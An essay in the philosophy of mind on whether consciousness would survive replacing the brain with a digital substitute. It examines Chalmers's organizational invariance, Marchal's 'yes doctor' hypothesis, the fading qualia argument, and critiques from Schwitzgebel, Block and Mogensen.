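# Would consciousness survive replacing the brain with a digital substitute? Functional invariance, the level of substitution, and the role of the body

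## What does it mean to replace a brain and keep its consciousness?

Brain replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon removes a person's brain, all at once or cell by cell, and installs a device that responds to every incoming nerve signal just as the brain would have. The person goes on walking, talking and complaining of headaches, but it is an open question whether anyone still feels the headaches. Zenon Pylyshyn, John Searle and other philosophers have discussed versions of the case since about 1980, mostly to test theories of what consciousness depends on. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) sorts those theories into two camps. Biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no silicon device could have it. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal structure rather than material, so a device with the right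 structure would be conscious too.

A being is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like for that being to be in the state it is in. The phrase is Thomas Nagel's, and philosophers often call this "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish it from wakefulness or self-knowledge. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, contrasts them with psychological properties such as learning and perceiving, which he takes to consist in a state's causes and effects. A device that replaces the brain and does everything the brain did has the psychological properties almost by definition, so the dispute is about its qualia.

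### Functional organization

Functionalists need a way to say what the device must share with the brain, if not the material. The usual answer is functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. According to Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, one specifies such an organization by giving three things:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
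- the dependency relations, which say how the next state of each component depends on the present states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the states.

The specification leaves open what the components are. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal relations among the parts match those on the list. They must match for every combination of states and inputs, including those that never occur.

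A system has many organizations at once, because we can divide it into parts more or less finely. Chalmers's example of a coarse division is the brain split into its two hemispheres. A finer division has single neurons as its parts, and we could go further, to molecules. The level of description, or grain, is how finely we divide the system into parts and distinguish their states.

### One circuit at three levels

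Consciousness researchers often work with toy networks of three to six on/off units, which are small enough that they can write out everything the network can do. Albantakis (2025) defends this practice in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) uses several three-unit circuits that count pulses and turn on an output at every eighth pulse.

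The coarsest description of such a circuit is a table of inputs and outputs, which leaves out everything inside the circuit. At each moment a pulse either arrives or does not. The output stays off for seven pulses, comes on with the eighth, and does not come on again until the sixteenth.

The box might contain three units, A, B and C, each on or off. They change only when a pulse arrives: A flips, B flips if A was on, and C flips if A and B were both on. This is a binary counter. Starting with all three units off, it runs through eight states, and the output turns on when it returns to the start. The description now has components, states and an update rule, which is all that Chalmers requires of a functional organization.

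One level further down, there are only voltages. A unit that engineers call "off" may be at 0.2 volts or 0.4, and a full description has to include how each voltage rises and falls between the settled values. Grouping the voltages into two states is partly a convention. But Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that once engineers have fixed a transistor's threshold, the device, not the convention, determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate.

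We can compare the counter with a shift register, a circuit in which units pass their states along a line. At each pulse, B takes A's old state and C takes B's. A takes the opposite of C's old state, unless A was on and B was off, in which case A copies C's old state. The two circuits run as follows, with states given in the order A, B, C and 1 meaning on and 0 meaning off.

| Pulses so far | Counter | Shift register |
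|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |
| 8 | 000, output on | 000, output on |

The two circuits have the same input-output table. Their whole-system states also match if we ignore what the states consist of and number them from 0 to 7, because each circuit has eight states in a ring and moves one place per pulse. But the counter has a unit, A, that flips at every pulse regardless of the other two, and the shift register has no such unit. So no pairing of the counter's units with the register's makes their update rules the same, even with "on" and "off" swapped.

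Chalmers calls a description a finite-state automaton if it uses a single label for the state of the whole system, and a combinatorial-state automaton if it lists the state of each part. The counter and the register realize the same finite-state automaton but different combinatorial-state automata. The second kind of description is much harder to satisfy, because the system must have separate parts that interact in the specified way.

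A copy can also differ from the original at a lower level. If someone rebuilds the counter from parts that run on a lower voltage, the copy matches the original unit for unit, but every voltmeter reading differs.

An input-output table gives some information about a system's internal states. Suppose we treat two internal states as the same whenever every possible future series of inputs would produce the same outputs from both. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) contains a theorem that any two systems with the same complete input-output behavior have the same structure of states after this merging. In the pulse counter, the merged states differ in how many pulses remain until the next output, so the table alone implies a ring of eight states. A four-unit circuit that ran through sixteen states, with one output halfway round and another at the end, would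 reduce to the same ring. The table does not determine how the states divide into parts or which part acts on which.

Whether that matters for consciousness is disputed. Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has within itself, and *IIT 4.0* assigns its pulse-counting circuits different structures even though they do the same job and pass through the same ring of states. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) argues instead that a measure of consciousness should depend only on the diagram of state transitions, which would make the counter and the register equivalent. Even if a three-unit circuit feels nothing, the example shows that "the same organization" is ambiguous until someone specifies the level of description.

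### Two claims about replacement

Chalmers claims that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. The grain is fine enough if it determines the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions, meaning what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and he allows that a coarser level might be. He adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise a man's sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization without sharing his experiences. Systems that meet both conditions are functional isomorphs.

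In other words, the principle is that consciousness is an organizational invariant, a property that survives any change that preserves the causal pattern. Most properties are not organizational invariants. Digestion, for example, would stop if a stomach's parts were replaced with metal ones that affected each other in the same pattern, because food would no longer break down. Being a computer does survive such changes, and Chalmers claims that feeling a headache does too.

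Taken literally, the clause about grain is loose enough to count the counter and the shift register as isomorphs, since the ring of eight states already determines everything either circuit would do. Chalmers clearly wants a stricter condition. In a paper he wrote in 1993 and published in 2012, he asks for a level fine enough to determine the *causation* of behavior, and he accepts that a giant lookup table, which merely stores an answer for every possible question, might match a person's behavior without having a mind. Ma and Kanai read organizational invariance in this stricter way, as requiring that the causal pattern among internal states stay the same. They object that it postulates a level when it should give a criterion for finding one.

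Bruno Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, instead assumes that there is some level of description at which his parts could be replaced with functionally correct digital substitutes without his noticing any change in his experience. He calls this the substitution level, and the assumption that it exists the "yes doctor" hypothesis, after the patient who says yes when the doctor offers an artificial brain. The hypothesis is one part of what he calls "comp". The other two are Church's thesis, on which all universal digital machines can compute the same functions, and the view that the truths of arithmetic hold independently of anyone. He uses these two in a longer argument about the origin of physical law, but they are not needed for the case of the artificial brain.

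Marchal adopts the hypothesis to see what follows from it, without arguing that it is true. *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023) introduces it through ordinary surgery. People can survive with an artificial heart or kidney, and the hypothesis is that the same holds for every part of the body, provided that the substitute copies the part in fine enough detail. Marchal sets no limit on how fine that detail may be.

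Side by side, and with the levels made explicit, the claims are these:

- *Organizational invariance.* For every level that fixes a conscious system's behavioral dispositions, any system that matches it at that level, in the corresponding state, has the same experiences.
- *Yes doctor.* There is at least one level such that, if a digital device correctly replaced my parts at that level, I would notice no change in my experience.

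The difference between "every" and "at least one" affects what would refute each hypothesis. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons with chips that fire exactly as the neurons did, and the patient behaves the same in all circumstances but no longer has any experience. Organizational invariance would then be false, but the yes doctor hypothesis could still be true, because a finer copy, down to the molecules, might have preserved the experience. This makes Marchal's hypothesis very hard to refute, but also less useful to a patient who wants to know whether a particular device, copying the brain at a particular level, would preserve their consciousness. Marchal thinks nobody can know the correct level, so the doctor has to bet on one.

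Marchal also makes a weaker claim about experience than Chalmers, who says that it will be identical. Marchal says only that the patient will be aware of no change. Marchal's claim could be true and Chalmers's false if experience can change without its subject noticing, a possibility that Chalmers tries to discredit with his arguments about neuron replacement.

In one respect, though, Marchal commits himself to more than Chalmers does. His substitute is digital, so there has to be a level at which a digital machine can do what the brain does. He accepts that if "my parts" turn out to include the entire universe, his hypothesis fails unless a computer could simulate the universe perfectly. Organizational invariance doesn't require that a computer can do what the brain does. If the brain relies at every level on some process that no computer can reproduce, yes doctor is false, but Chalmers's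 principle may still be true. So neither claim implies the other. Chalmers's principle does imply Marchal's hypothesis if we add the premise that some digital device could realize the brain's organization at a level that fixes behavior. Marchal's hypothesis would need more than this to imply Chalmers's principle, because even if consciousness survives substitution at one level, perhaps an extremely fine one, that gives no reason to think it survives at the coarser levels that also fix behavior.

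### Natural possibility

People can easily imagine a silicon isomorph that has no conscious experience (absent qualia), or one that sees blue where the original sees red (inverted qualia). Chalmers concedes that both cases are intelligible and may even be logically possible, in the sense that one can describe them without contradiction. But he denies that they are naturally possible, that is, allowed by the laws of nature in our world. He points out that a world without relativity is also intelligible, and that this is no evidence against Einstein. Being able to picture an unconscious isomorph is therefore compatible with his view.

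Because the principle is about natural laws, it is neutral on what consciousness ultimately is. It is compatible with materialism, on which consciousness is nothing over and above a physical process, and with the view that consciousness is a further feature of the world that the laws of nature tie to certain kinds of organization. Chalmers holds the second view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism. He thinks that organization is enough to guarantee experience in our world, but that this does not imply that experience is the same thing as organization.

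The principle is also conditional. It describes what a functional isomorph of a conscious brain would experience, but does not establish that a silicon one can exist. Chalmers sets aside technological doubts, such as whether the skull has enough room or the surgeon enough skill, because they have no bearing on the laws that connect organization with experience. A deeper doubt is whether silicon could do a neuron's work even in principle. He replies that if it could not, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle, because none of them would be an isomorph. In *Mind Uploading* he calls the possibility of such isomorphs a substantive claim and assumes it for the sake of the argument.

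Mogensen (2025), a critic, makes the same point in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Citing the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, he writes that organizational invariance is consistent with the hypothesis that the only naturally possible isomorphs of a conscious brain are made of neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and the like. A patient who held that view could fully accept Chalmers's principle and still have excellent reason to refuse the operation.

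A patient could accept the principle and still refuse the operation, because the resulting person might be conscious but not be the patient. Chalmers shows that these two issues can have different answers. If a man has a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, the twin is a functional isomorph and, on the principle, has exactly the same kind of experience. Yet if someone kills the man and spares the twin, the man is dead. Personal identity is therefore not an organizational invariant, whether or not consciousness is. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but he is unsure about a procedure that scans the brain, destroys it and starts up a copy. "Saying yes to the doctor" involves both issues, since few patients would agree to an operation that replaced them with someone else, even someone conscious and content. Whether experience would stay the same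 is a narrower question, and one can pursue it without settling whether the patient survives.

### Level, boundary, medium

Anyone planning a substitution would have to choose a level. For the counter, the candidates were the table, the units and the voltages. For a brain, they range from whole regions through neurons and synapses down to molecules. Mogensen remarks that although Chalmers describes replacing neurons one by one, coarser and finer replacements are also conceivable.

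The planner would also have to decide which parts to replace. Suppose an engineer replaces only unit C of the counter, using a part that works by light. The new part needs input from A and B, which use voltages, so the engineer needs a transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another, wherever old and new parts meet. Chalmers's artificial neurons also have transducers. Each chip converts incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form, computes, and converts the result back. Once two neighboring neurons have both been replaced, an ordinary digital connection can replace the transducers between them. By the end, all the neurons have been replaced, along with the glial cells if they matter to the organization, but the body remains and communicates with the new brain through transducers. The version in *Mind Uploading* also replaces the body, with either artificial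 or simulated limbs and senses. Marchal at first supposes that the relevant part is the brain in the skull, then drops that assumption. His "generalized brain" is whatever a machine must emulate for the person to survive, and it may be far larger than the organ.

The replacement also needs a medium, which could be a separate chip for each neuron or a single computer that runs a model of them all. Chalmers thinks that a network of water pipes or a very large population of people would work if it had the right organization. Marchal asks only about digital machines, and critics of both deny that a program running on an ordinary computer has the brain's organization. The level of substitution limits the choice of medium. If a copy of the counter has to match only which units are on and which are off, relays or water valves will work. If it has to match the original's voltages to a thousandth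 of a volt from moment to moment, the builder will need nearly the same transistors.

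## Why would experience not fade as neurons are replaced?

The best-known argument for organizational invariance starts with an imagined operation in which surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time. Pylyshyn described a version of this scenario in 1980, before the principle was proposed, in a short commentary on "Minds, Brains, and Programs", the essay in which Searle denied that running the right program is enough for understanding. Steven Savitt took it up in the same journal in 1982, Tom Cuda in his 1985 article "Against Neural Chauvinism", and the roboticist Hans Moravec in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Searle gave his own version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

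Most of the later debate concerns Chalmers's "fading qualia" version, which he published in 1995 and again in a book in 1996. He at first thought that a companion argument, about changes in the kind of experience, was stronger, but Mogensen reports that he now thinks the fading qualia argument is. Mogensen rejects that argument but calls it perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material.

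Chalmers wanted an argument because he thought appeals to intuition had led to a stand-off. Ned Block had imagined the people of China organized to do the work of neurons, and he found the idea that this would produce a group mind bizarre. Chalmers replied that a hundred billion neurons producing a mind seems just as bizarre, and yet they do. He thinks gradual replacement can break the stand-off, although it proves nothing outright. He compares it to Schrödinger's cat in quantum mechanics, because every theory has to account for the case and some accounts are harder to believe than others.

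### From a person to Robot

Chalmers argues by reductio, assuming that organizational invariance is false and deriving a conclusion that is hard to accept. Suppose he is at a basketball game, with fans shouting, the smell of junk food, bright red and yellow uniforms on the court, and a throbbing headache. Robot has the same functional organization as Chalmers, but with silicon chips in place of neurons. It takes in the same scene and behaves the same way, but by assumption it experiences nothing, because silicon is the wrong material.

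He imagines a long series of intermediate systems between himself and Robot. The first replaces one neuron with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. The second has two chips side by side, and so on until no neurons remain. Only the chips at the edge of the silicon region need transducers. Every chip sends its neighbors the signals that the old neuron would have sent, so the remaining neurons fire just as they would have in the intact brain, and the system goes on saying the same things.

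We can set the argument out in six steps:

1. Robot, a functional isomorph of a conscious person, has no experiences. (This is the assumption to be refuted.)
2. A series of functional isomorphs leads from the person to Robot, and each differs from the next by one neuron.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades by degrees.
4. It does not stop suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it is experiencing.
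6. No conscious, rational system whose mechanisms are unimpaired is that wrong about its own experience.

If the other five are true, the first is false, and Robot is conscious after all.

The sixth premise is that a rational subject could not be so badly mistaken. Without it, the other premises give no reason to think Robot conscious. Chalmers considers it much more plausible than its denial, though he does not claim to know it for certain. Critics also dispute other premises. Some doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, and Mogensen appeals to vagueness to reject the choice between stopping and fading.

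### Sudden loss

If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would wipe out an entire field of experience. A surgeon could put the neuron back and take it out again, and the patient's experience of the basketball game would return and then vanish. Chalmers finds this close to absurd. Any stopping point, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would be arbitrary. Sudden disappearance seems even less plausible if the crucial neuron is replaced in stages, because replacing a few molecules would then be enough to end the experience.

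He adds that the laws of nature would then contain a jump unlike any we know of. Small causes have large effects in some physical systems, but the effect still varies continuously with the cause. Even a steep continuous decline passes through the intermediate values that a sudden stop would skip, so these systems are models of fast fading and don't support sudden loss.

Schwitzgebel (2024) agrees on this point in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, though he rejects the argument as a whole. He gives the empirical reason that a difference of one neuron rarely matters much to a brain unless its effects cascade. The effects cannot cascade in the series, because each chip sends exactly what its neuron would have sent.

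Experience that blinks off and on may be less strange than it sounds, however. Mogensen cites evidence that ordinary experience might come in discrete frames, separated by gaps that go unnoticed because no one is there to notice them. This does not answer the objection about arbitrary thresholds and discontinuous laws, but Mogensen's own response to the argument does not require experience to stop suddenly.

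### Joe

The other possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers calls a system about halfway along the series Joe. Joe's experience has degraded a good deal but not disappeared. He might see tepid pink instead of bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble, and feel a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. He has also lost many distinctions, so several shades of red on the court look the same to him. Some distinctions must disappear before the end, because if they all lasted until the final moment, the loss would be sudden.

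Schwitzgebel has a reservation about the example, because pink is a different color from red and seeing it is not obviously *less* of an experience. He thinks borderline consciousness is difficult or impossible to imagine from the inside, so any attempt to picture it will mislead. He does not press the point, and the argument needs only that Joe's experience is much poorer than the original person's.

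Joe says none of this, because he is a functional isomorph of the person at the game. He exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. If we define a judgment by its role in a person's thinking, he also *judges* that the uniforms look vivid. No amount of reflection will correct him, since his reflections run as they would have in the original brain.

Chalmers thinks that ordinary cases of fading experience support him. People lose awareness gradually as they fall asleep. Experience presumably also dwindles as we go back along our line of descent to creatures like trilobites. A dog has poorer color experience than we do, and it is also worse at telling colors apart. In all these cases, functioning declines along with experience. A drowsy man does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences unless he has begun to dream, in which case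 he may be having them. Joe's eyes and brain, however, can still discriminate between wavelengths that look the same to him. As far as we know, we have never encountered a case like his.

Robot is also wrong about its experience, if it has beliefs at all. Chalmers finds this easier to accept because, without experience, there is in a sense nobody to be wrong. He moves from Robot to Joe because Joe has experiences and thinks clearly, but is still mistaken about what he experiences.

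### Could Joe know?

Searle's version of the operation suggests that Joe might not be mistaken. In the passage that Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the patient's conscious experience shrinks as silicon replaces the neurons, while outward behavior stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything is going dark, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, "I see a red object in front of me." The patient correctly believes that experience is being lost, but this belief has no effect on what the body does. If that could happen, the fifth premise would be false, because experience could fade without anyone being wrong about it.

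Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could account for the new beliefs. They could hardly reside in the surviving neurons, which are doing exactly what they would have done had the patient been enjoying the game. They could not reside in the chips either, since Searle would not suggest that silicon supports beliefs of its own. The remaining option is that neurons and silicon interact to produce horror and despair without changing any process in the head. Chalmers says that unless beliefs belong to an immaterial mind, they must make some difference to how the system works, even if they never affect behavior.

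Searle could reply that the patient's head has changed physically, since silicon has replaced tissue, and that the patient now believes something different because beliefs depend on the head's physical state. Chalmers anticipates this reply and objects that it would make the rules linking matter to thought capricious, since the same organization would yield "pretty colors!" in neurons and "alas!" in silicon. The objection seems right for the patient Searle describes, who hears a question, works out what has happened, tries to speak and is appalled to fail. These thoughts unfold over time, each leading to the next, but no sequence of events in the patient's head corresponds to them. Searle also considers that the silicon might slowly paralyze the patient, but then the chips would not have preserved the brain's organization, and organizational invariance would not apply.

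A more modest proposal would change the content of Joe's judgments without adding new ones. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe "containment" views of introspection, on which a properly formed judgment about an experience has that experience as a part, as when someone thinks "I'm experiencing *this*." They cite one of Chalmers's own later papers as a defense of such views. On a containment view, Joe's thought "I'm experiencing *this*" is about his dull pink and is true, although his neurons and chips do what they would have done anyway. The reply to Searle does not rule this out, because the proposal requires no extra train of thought.

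It does not help much, though. Joe also judges that the red is bright and that he is seeing a dozen shades when he sees only one. Those judgments are false whatever we think about the first. So the fifth premise looks sound, at least for anyone who agrees that a chain of reasoning needs some process to carry it out.

### Is Joe impaired?

An obvious objection to the sixth premise is that some people are massively wrong about their experience. In blindness denial, patients who have lost their sight insist that they can see, though they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational. The mechanisms by which they form beliefs are damaged, and a person with such damage might believe anything. Joe, by contrast, is rational. His beliefs follow from one another as well as anybody's do, and he is sensible in conversation. The premise therefore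 has to be limited to systems whose mechanisms are unimpaired.

In a 2023 book, Block attacks the qualification. According to Mogensen, Block suggests that Joe does have a functional pathology, on a natural reading of the term, because the processes by which Joe introspects are misfiring completely. Chalmers had argued that these processes must work as well as the original person's, since the two people are functionally isomorphic. Block objects that this begs the question, because it defines health and pathology by functional organization when the dispute is about whether functional organization settles everything that matters.

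The objection is a good one, as two possible definitions of "unimpaired" show. If it means "organized like a healthy brain", then the sixth premise is that nothing organized like a healthy conscious brain could be badly wrong about its own experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends partly on material has no reason to grant that. If instead a system is unimpaired only if it can tell by introspection what it is experiencing, then Joe is impaired, because he can't, and the premise does not apply to him.

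Chalmers could avoid the word and argue by induction. Every conscious person we have met who reasons well and pays attention has been roughly right about how bright things look to them and how much pain they feel, so Joe probably would be too. Schwitzgebel quotes Block's remark that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability." This version does not beg the question, but it is weaker, because the familiar cases all involve brains made of neurons and the dispute is over what happens when silicon replaces some of them.

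Mogensen agrees that the argument's assumptions about introspection need a clearer statement and stronger support. But he finds Joe's case intuitively bizarre, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

### Would anyone who doubts Robot trust Joe?

Schwitzgebel has a different objection, which he first developed with David Billy Udell against the philosopher Susan Schneider's "Chip Test". Schneider proposed the test in 2019 to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Doctors replace parts of a person's brain with chips, one at a time, and after each step the person introspects and reports whether any experience has gone missing. If something has, the doctors stop. If they replace the whole brain and the person never detects a loss, silicon passes the test.

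Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". Schneider wants a test because a fully silicon person might claim to be conscious and be wrong. Anyone who shares that worry will distrust the final report. But the person giving it differs only slightly from the person who gave the one before, so it is unclear why the earlier report should be trusted either. People who do trust the final report already believe that silicon can support consciousness, so they do not need a test. The test is useful only to someone who doubts the last report but believes the earlier ones, which is an odd combination.

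Udell and Schwitzgebel use a toy model to explain how the earlier reports could be wrong. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that checks what the person is experiencing by querying other regions. Surgeons replace the region that normally hosts the experience of thirst with a chip that handles signals in the same way. The module gets the same answer as before, so the person concludes, after careful reflection, that the thirst is still there. The person would conclude this whether or not the chip hosted any thirst. Udell and Schwitzgebel don't believe that introspection is this simple, but they think a similar story holds for more realistic models, as long as the replacements do the same work as the originals.

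Schneider's chips need not match neurons at a fine scale, and she thinks in practice they could not. A patient might therefore notice something, if only because a chip sent the wrong signals. In Chalmers's series no chip sends a different signal, so the patient could not detect a loss of experience even if there were one. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore stronger against Chalmers's argument than against Schneider's test, for which they devised it.

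Schwitzgebel himself applies this to the fading qualia argument in his 2024 essay. The argument is for people who have not decided whether Robot is conscious. They must regard Robot's reports of vivid red experiences as weak evidence, or they would not need an argument. But they trust the reports of the ordinary person at the other end of the series. When they judge the systems in between, they could extend that trust toward Robot or extend their distrust of Robot toward the ordinary person, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the setup that favors extending trust.

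He strengthens this point by comparing two nearly identical systems from the middle of the series. One is close enough to Robot that, if Robot is unconscious, we can assume it is too. The other, slightly closer to the human, may have some faint experience left. Someone who doubts Robot's reports should doubt the first system's reports for the same reason. They would then seem to have little reason to trust the second system's, since it has nearly the same parts and says the same things.

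Insisting that introspection cannot err does not help either. People who hold that view will say that Robot has no experience to introspect, so its apparent reports must come from some other process. But they then have to ask whether Joe really introspects. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that ordinary people are unreliable judges of their current experience, but his objection here does not rely on that claim and works even if human introspection is excellent.

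Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Chalmers, who never offers Joe's reports as *evidence* about Joe's experience. Everybody agrees in advance what Joe will say, and if his reports settled what he experiences, Robot's would do the same for Robot. Chalmers relies on a generalization about conscious, rational beings, and he can justify applying it to Joe and not to Robot because Joe is conscious. The two nearly identical systems in the middle may differ in just this respect.

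But that defense helps him only a little. Joe's remaining experience doesn't affect any signal in his head that could change what he says, and he would say the same things if he had more experience or none. So being conscious cannot keep his judgments accurate. Ordinary people's judgments about their experience are accurate because certain signals occur together with certain experiences. Someone who suspects that experience depends on neurons will add that they occur together because the signals come from neurons, and will expect the signals to continue without the matching experiences as the neurons are replaced. That person would therefore expect Joe's mistake, and it adds nothing strange to the idea that Robot is unconscious.

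### How much of the argument is left?

A commenter in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper argues from introspection without requiring anyone to trust Joe. The commenter compares a biological brain with a simulation of it. Introspection is sensitive only to causal structure, the commenter says, so the two brains end up with the same beliefs about their qualia. If only the biological brain has qualia, its beliefs are true and the simulation's are false, although the same kind of process produced both. It would be a surprising coincidence if ours were the true ones.

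This puts the strain on us, where Chalmers had put it on Joe, and I think it is a better place for it.

The commenter's challenge is to explain why human beings are right about their own experience, and anyone who ties experience to neurons has to meet it. One answer is that experience causes our beliefs about it. A vending machine that recognizes coins by size and weight identifies nearly every coin in circulation correctly. It will also accept a blank disc of the same size and weight, but that doesn't mean the machine is broken or that its good record with real coins was a coincidence. Similarly, if an experience consists in neural activity, and that activity causes our beliefs about the experience, those beliefs will be reliable in brains like ours and unreliable where something else produces the same signals. People who think that experience has no effect on what anyone believes can't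 give this answer, so they still need another explanation of why our beliefs match our experience.

The fading qualia argument shows only that anyone who believes Robot is unconscious must accept that experience disappears suddenly, that beings like Joe are possible, or that experience runs out in some third way. Someone who starts out convinced that clear-headed people cannot be badly wrong about how things look to them should reject Joe's case and give up the belief that Robot is unconscious. A reader who starts out neutral has less reason to do so. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if Chalmers, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all correct. But his neutral reader already suspects that nature may be inelegant in this respect, so elegance alone should not change that reader's view much.

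Schwitzgebel accepts a conclusion close to Chalmers's for a different reason. The universe probably contains many species with sophisticated behavior and very different makeups, and he thinks it unlikely that humans are among a lucky few made of the right material for consciousness. This argument does not depend on introspection by someone whose neurons are being replaced.

The fading qualia argument also applies to systems stranger than silicon chips. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons one by one with tiny people, or with people of normal size who have radio links to the body, which leads to something like Block's population of China. He then has each worker take over more components, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single person does everything. If the causal organization survives all this, he says, the system has experiences, though the worker need not share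 them. A reader who finds that incredible can instead conclude that beings like Joe are possible after all. Chalmers would say that a conscious population is no more incredible than a conscious mass of neurons, but both sides are then relying on intuition again.

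## Could consciousness run out without fading or suddenly stopping?

According to the fading qualia argument, experience could disappear in only two ways as chips replace neurons. It could stop at a single step, or it could fade and leave someone as mistaken as Joe. The paradox of the heap also relies on a long series of tiny changes, and some critics think Chalmers makes the same mistake found in that paradox.

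A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. It would be no better to argue that the person at the basketball game is conscious, that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

Chalmers replies that heap arguments get their force from ignoring the vague cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas he allows that there may be a continuum between full consciousness and none. He rules out the middle of the continuum because Joe would be wrong about his own experience there. Mogensen accepts that Chalmers never uses the premise about single neurons, but thinks he has overlooked one kind of continuum. Chalmers pictures the middle of the series as dimmer and dimmer experiences, whereas the piles in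 the middle of the sand series are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps.

### Borderline cases in the middle

In Mogensen's description, it is determinate (a definite fact) at the start of the series that the subject has the original vivid experience of the game. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the subject has that experience and determinate that they have no other, so it is indeterminate whether they are experiencing anything. By the end, it is determinate that they have no experience. At no stage does the subject have a faded experience, such as seeing tepid pink or hearing the crowd as a distant rumble.

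This description makes sense on a biological theory that identifies an experience with a certain pattern of activity across a brain, and not with the same pattern in just any material. The operation changes the material but keeps the overall pattern the same, so no step produces the pattern for a dimmer experience. However, it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern is still one of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is definitely never a bronze of somebody else.

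Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons replace the brain in 100 equal steps. Up to step 30 the system's activity clearly counts as brain activity, and from step 70 it clearly does not. In between, there are 40 places to draw the line: between steps 30 and 31, between 31 and 32, and so on up to 69 and 70. Each is an admissible cut-off, a way of making "brain activity" precise without misusing the term.

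| Steps completed | Cut-offs (of 40) on which this is still brain activity | Does the subject have the original experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | Indeterminate |
| 50 | 20 | Indeterminate |
| 60 | 10 | Indeterminate |
| 70 | 0 | No |

Mogensen works mainly with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it holds on every admissible cut-off, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. In the version he uses, a statement also has a higher degree of truth the more cut-offs it holds on. "The subject is conscious" is then half true at step 50. Consciousness declines only in the sense that each replacement between steps 30 and 70 lowers this statement's degree of truth by one-fortieth.

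We cannot truly say of any step that it was the loss. To say that the 51st step was the loss means that the subject had the experience after step 50 and lacked it after step 51. That holds on the cut-off between those two steps but fails on the other 39, so the statement is not true. The same goes for every other step in the borderline range, and for any step outside that range the corresponding statement fails on all 40 cut-offs.

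Joe is no longer a counterexample to Chalmers's principle about introspection, because he is never both conscious and mistaken on the same cut-off. At step 50, he is fully conscious on 20 of the cut-offs, where his reports of bright red are correct, and has no experience on the other 20, like Robot. Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, which is not true, but so will Robot, and anyone who denies organizational invariance has already accepted that about Robot. Chalmers bases his principle on the conscious beings we know, and Mogensen points out that we know no uncontroversial borderline cases from which to generalize.

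Mogensen acknowledges that his response still has an odd consequence. Supervaluationists must say it is true that the experience disappears at some step, because this holds on all 40 cut-offs, but they cannot truly say of any particular step that the experience disappears there. This seems harmless if consciousness is simply a kind of brain activity, because the cut-offs are then 40 ways of using a term, and the laws of nature contain no jump at any of them. But Chalmers thinks consciousness is a further feature of the world. On his view, we can't find out whether that feature is present at step 50 by deciding how to use "brain activity". Mogensen's response therefore suits materialists better than people who share Chalmers's metaphysics.

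### What if there is a sharp line?

Epistemicists hold that every vague term has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. If they are right, one of the 40 cut-offs is correct, and vivid experience does stop suddenly. Mogensen thinks a biological theorist can accept this. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but as long as the sentence is readable, it describes socks exactly as bright as before.

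He suggests that an experience might wear out in the same way while what it represents stays the same to the end. Joe would not notice, but this is hardly surprising, because people rarely if ever notice features of an experience apart from what it presents. When they try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually find themselves attending to the blue of the sky. This is more convincing for the uniforms than for the headache, because it is harder to see what could wear thin in a throbbing pain that went on hurting just as much.

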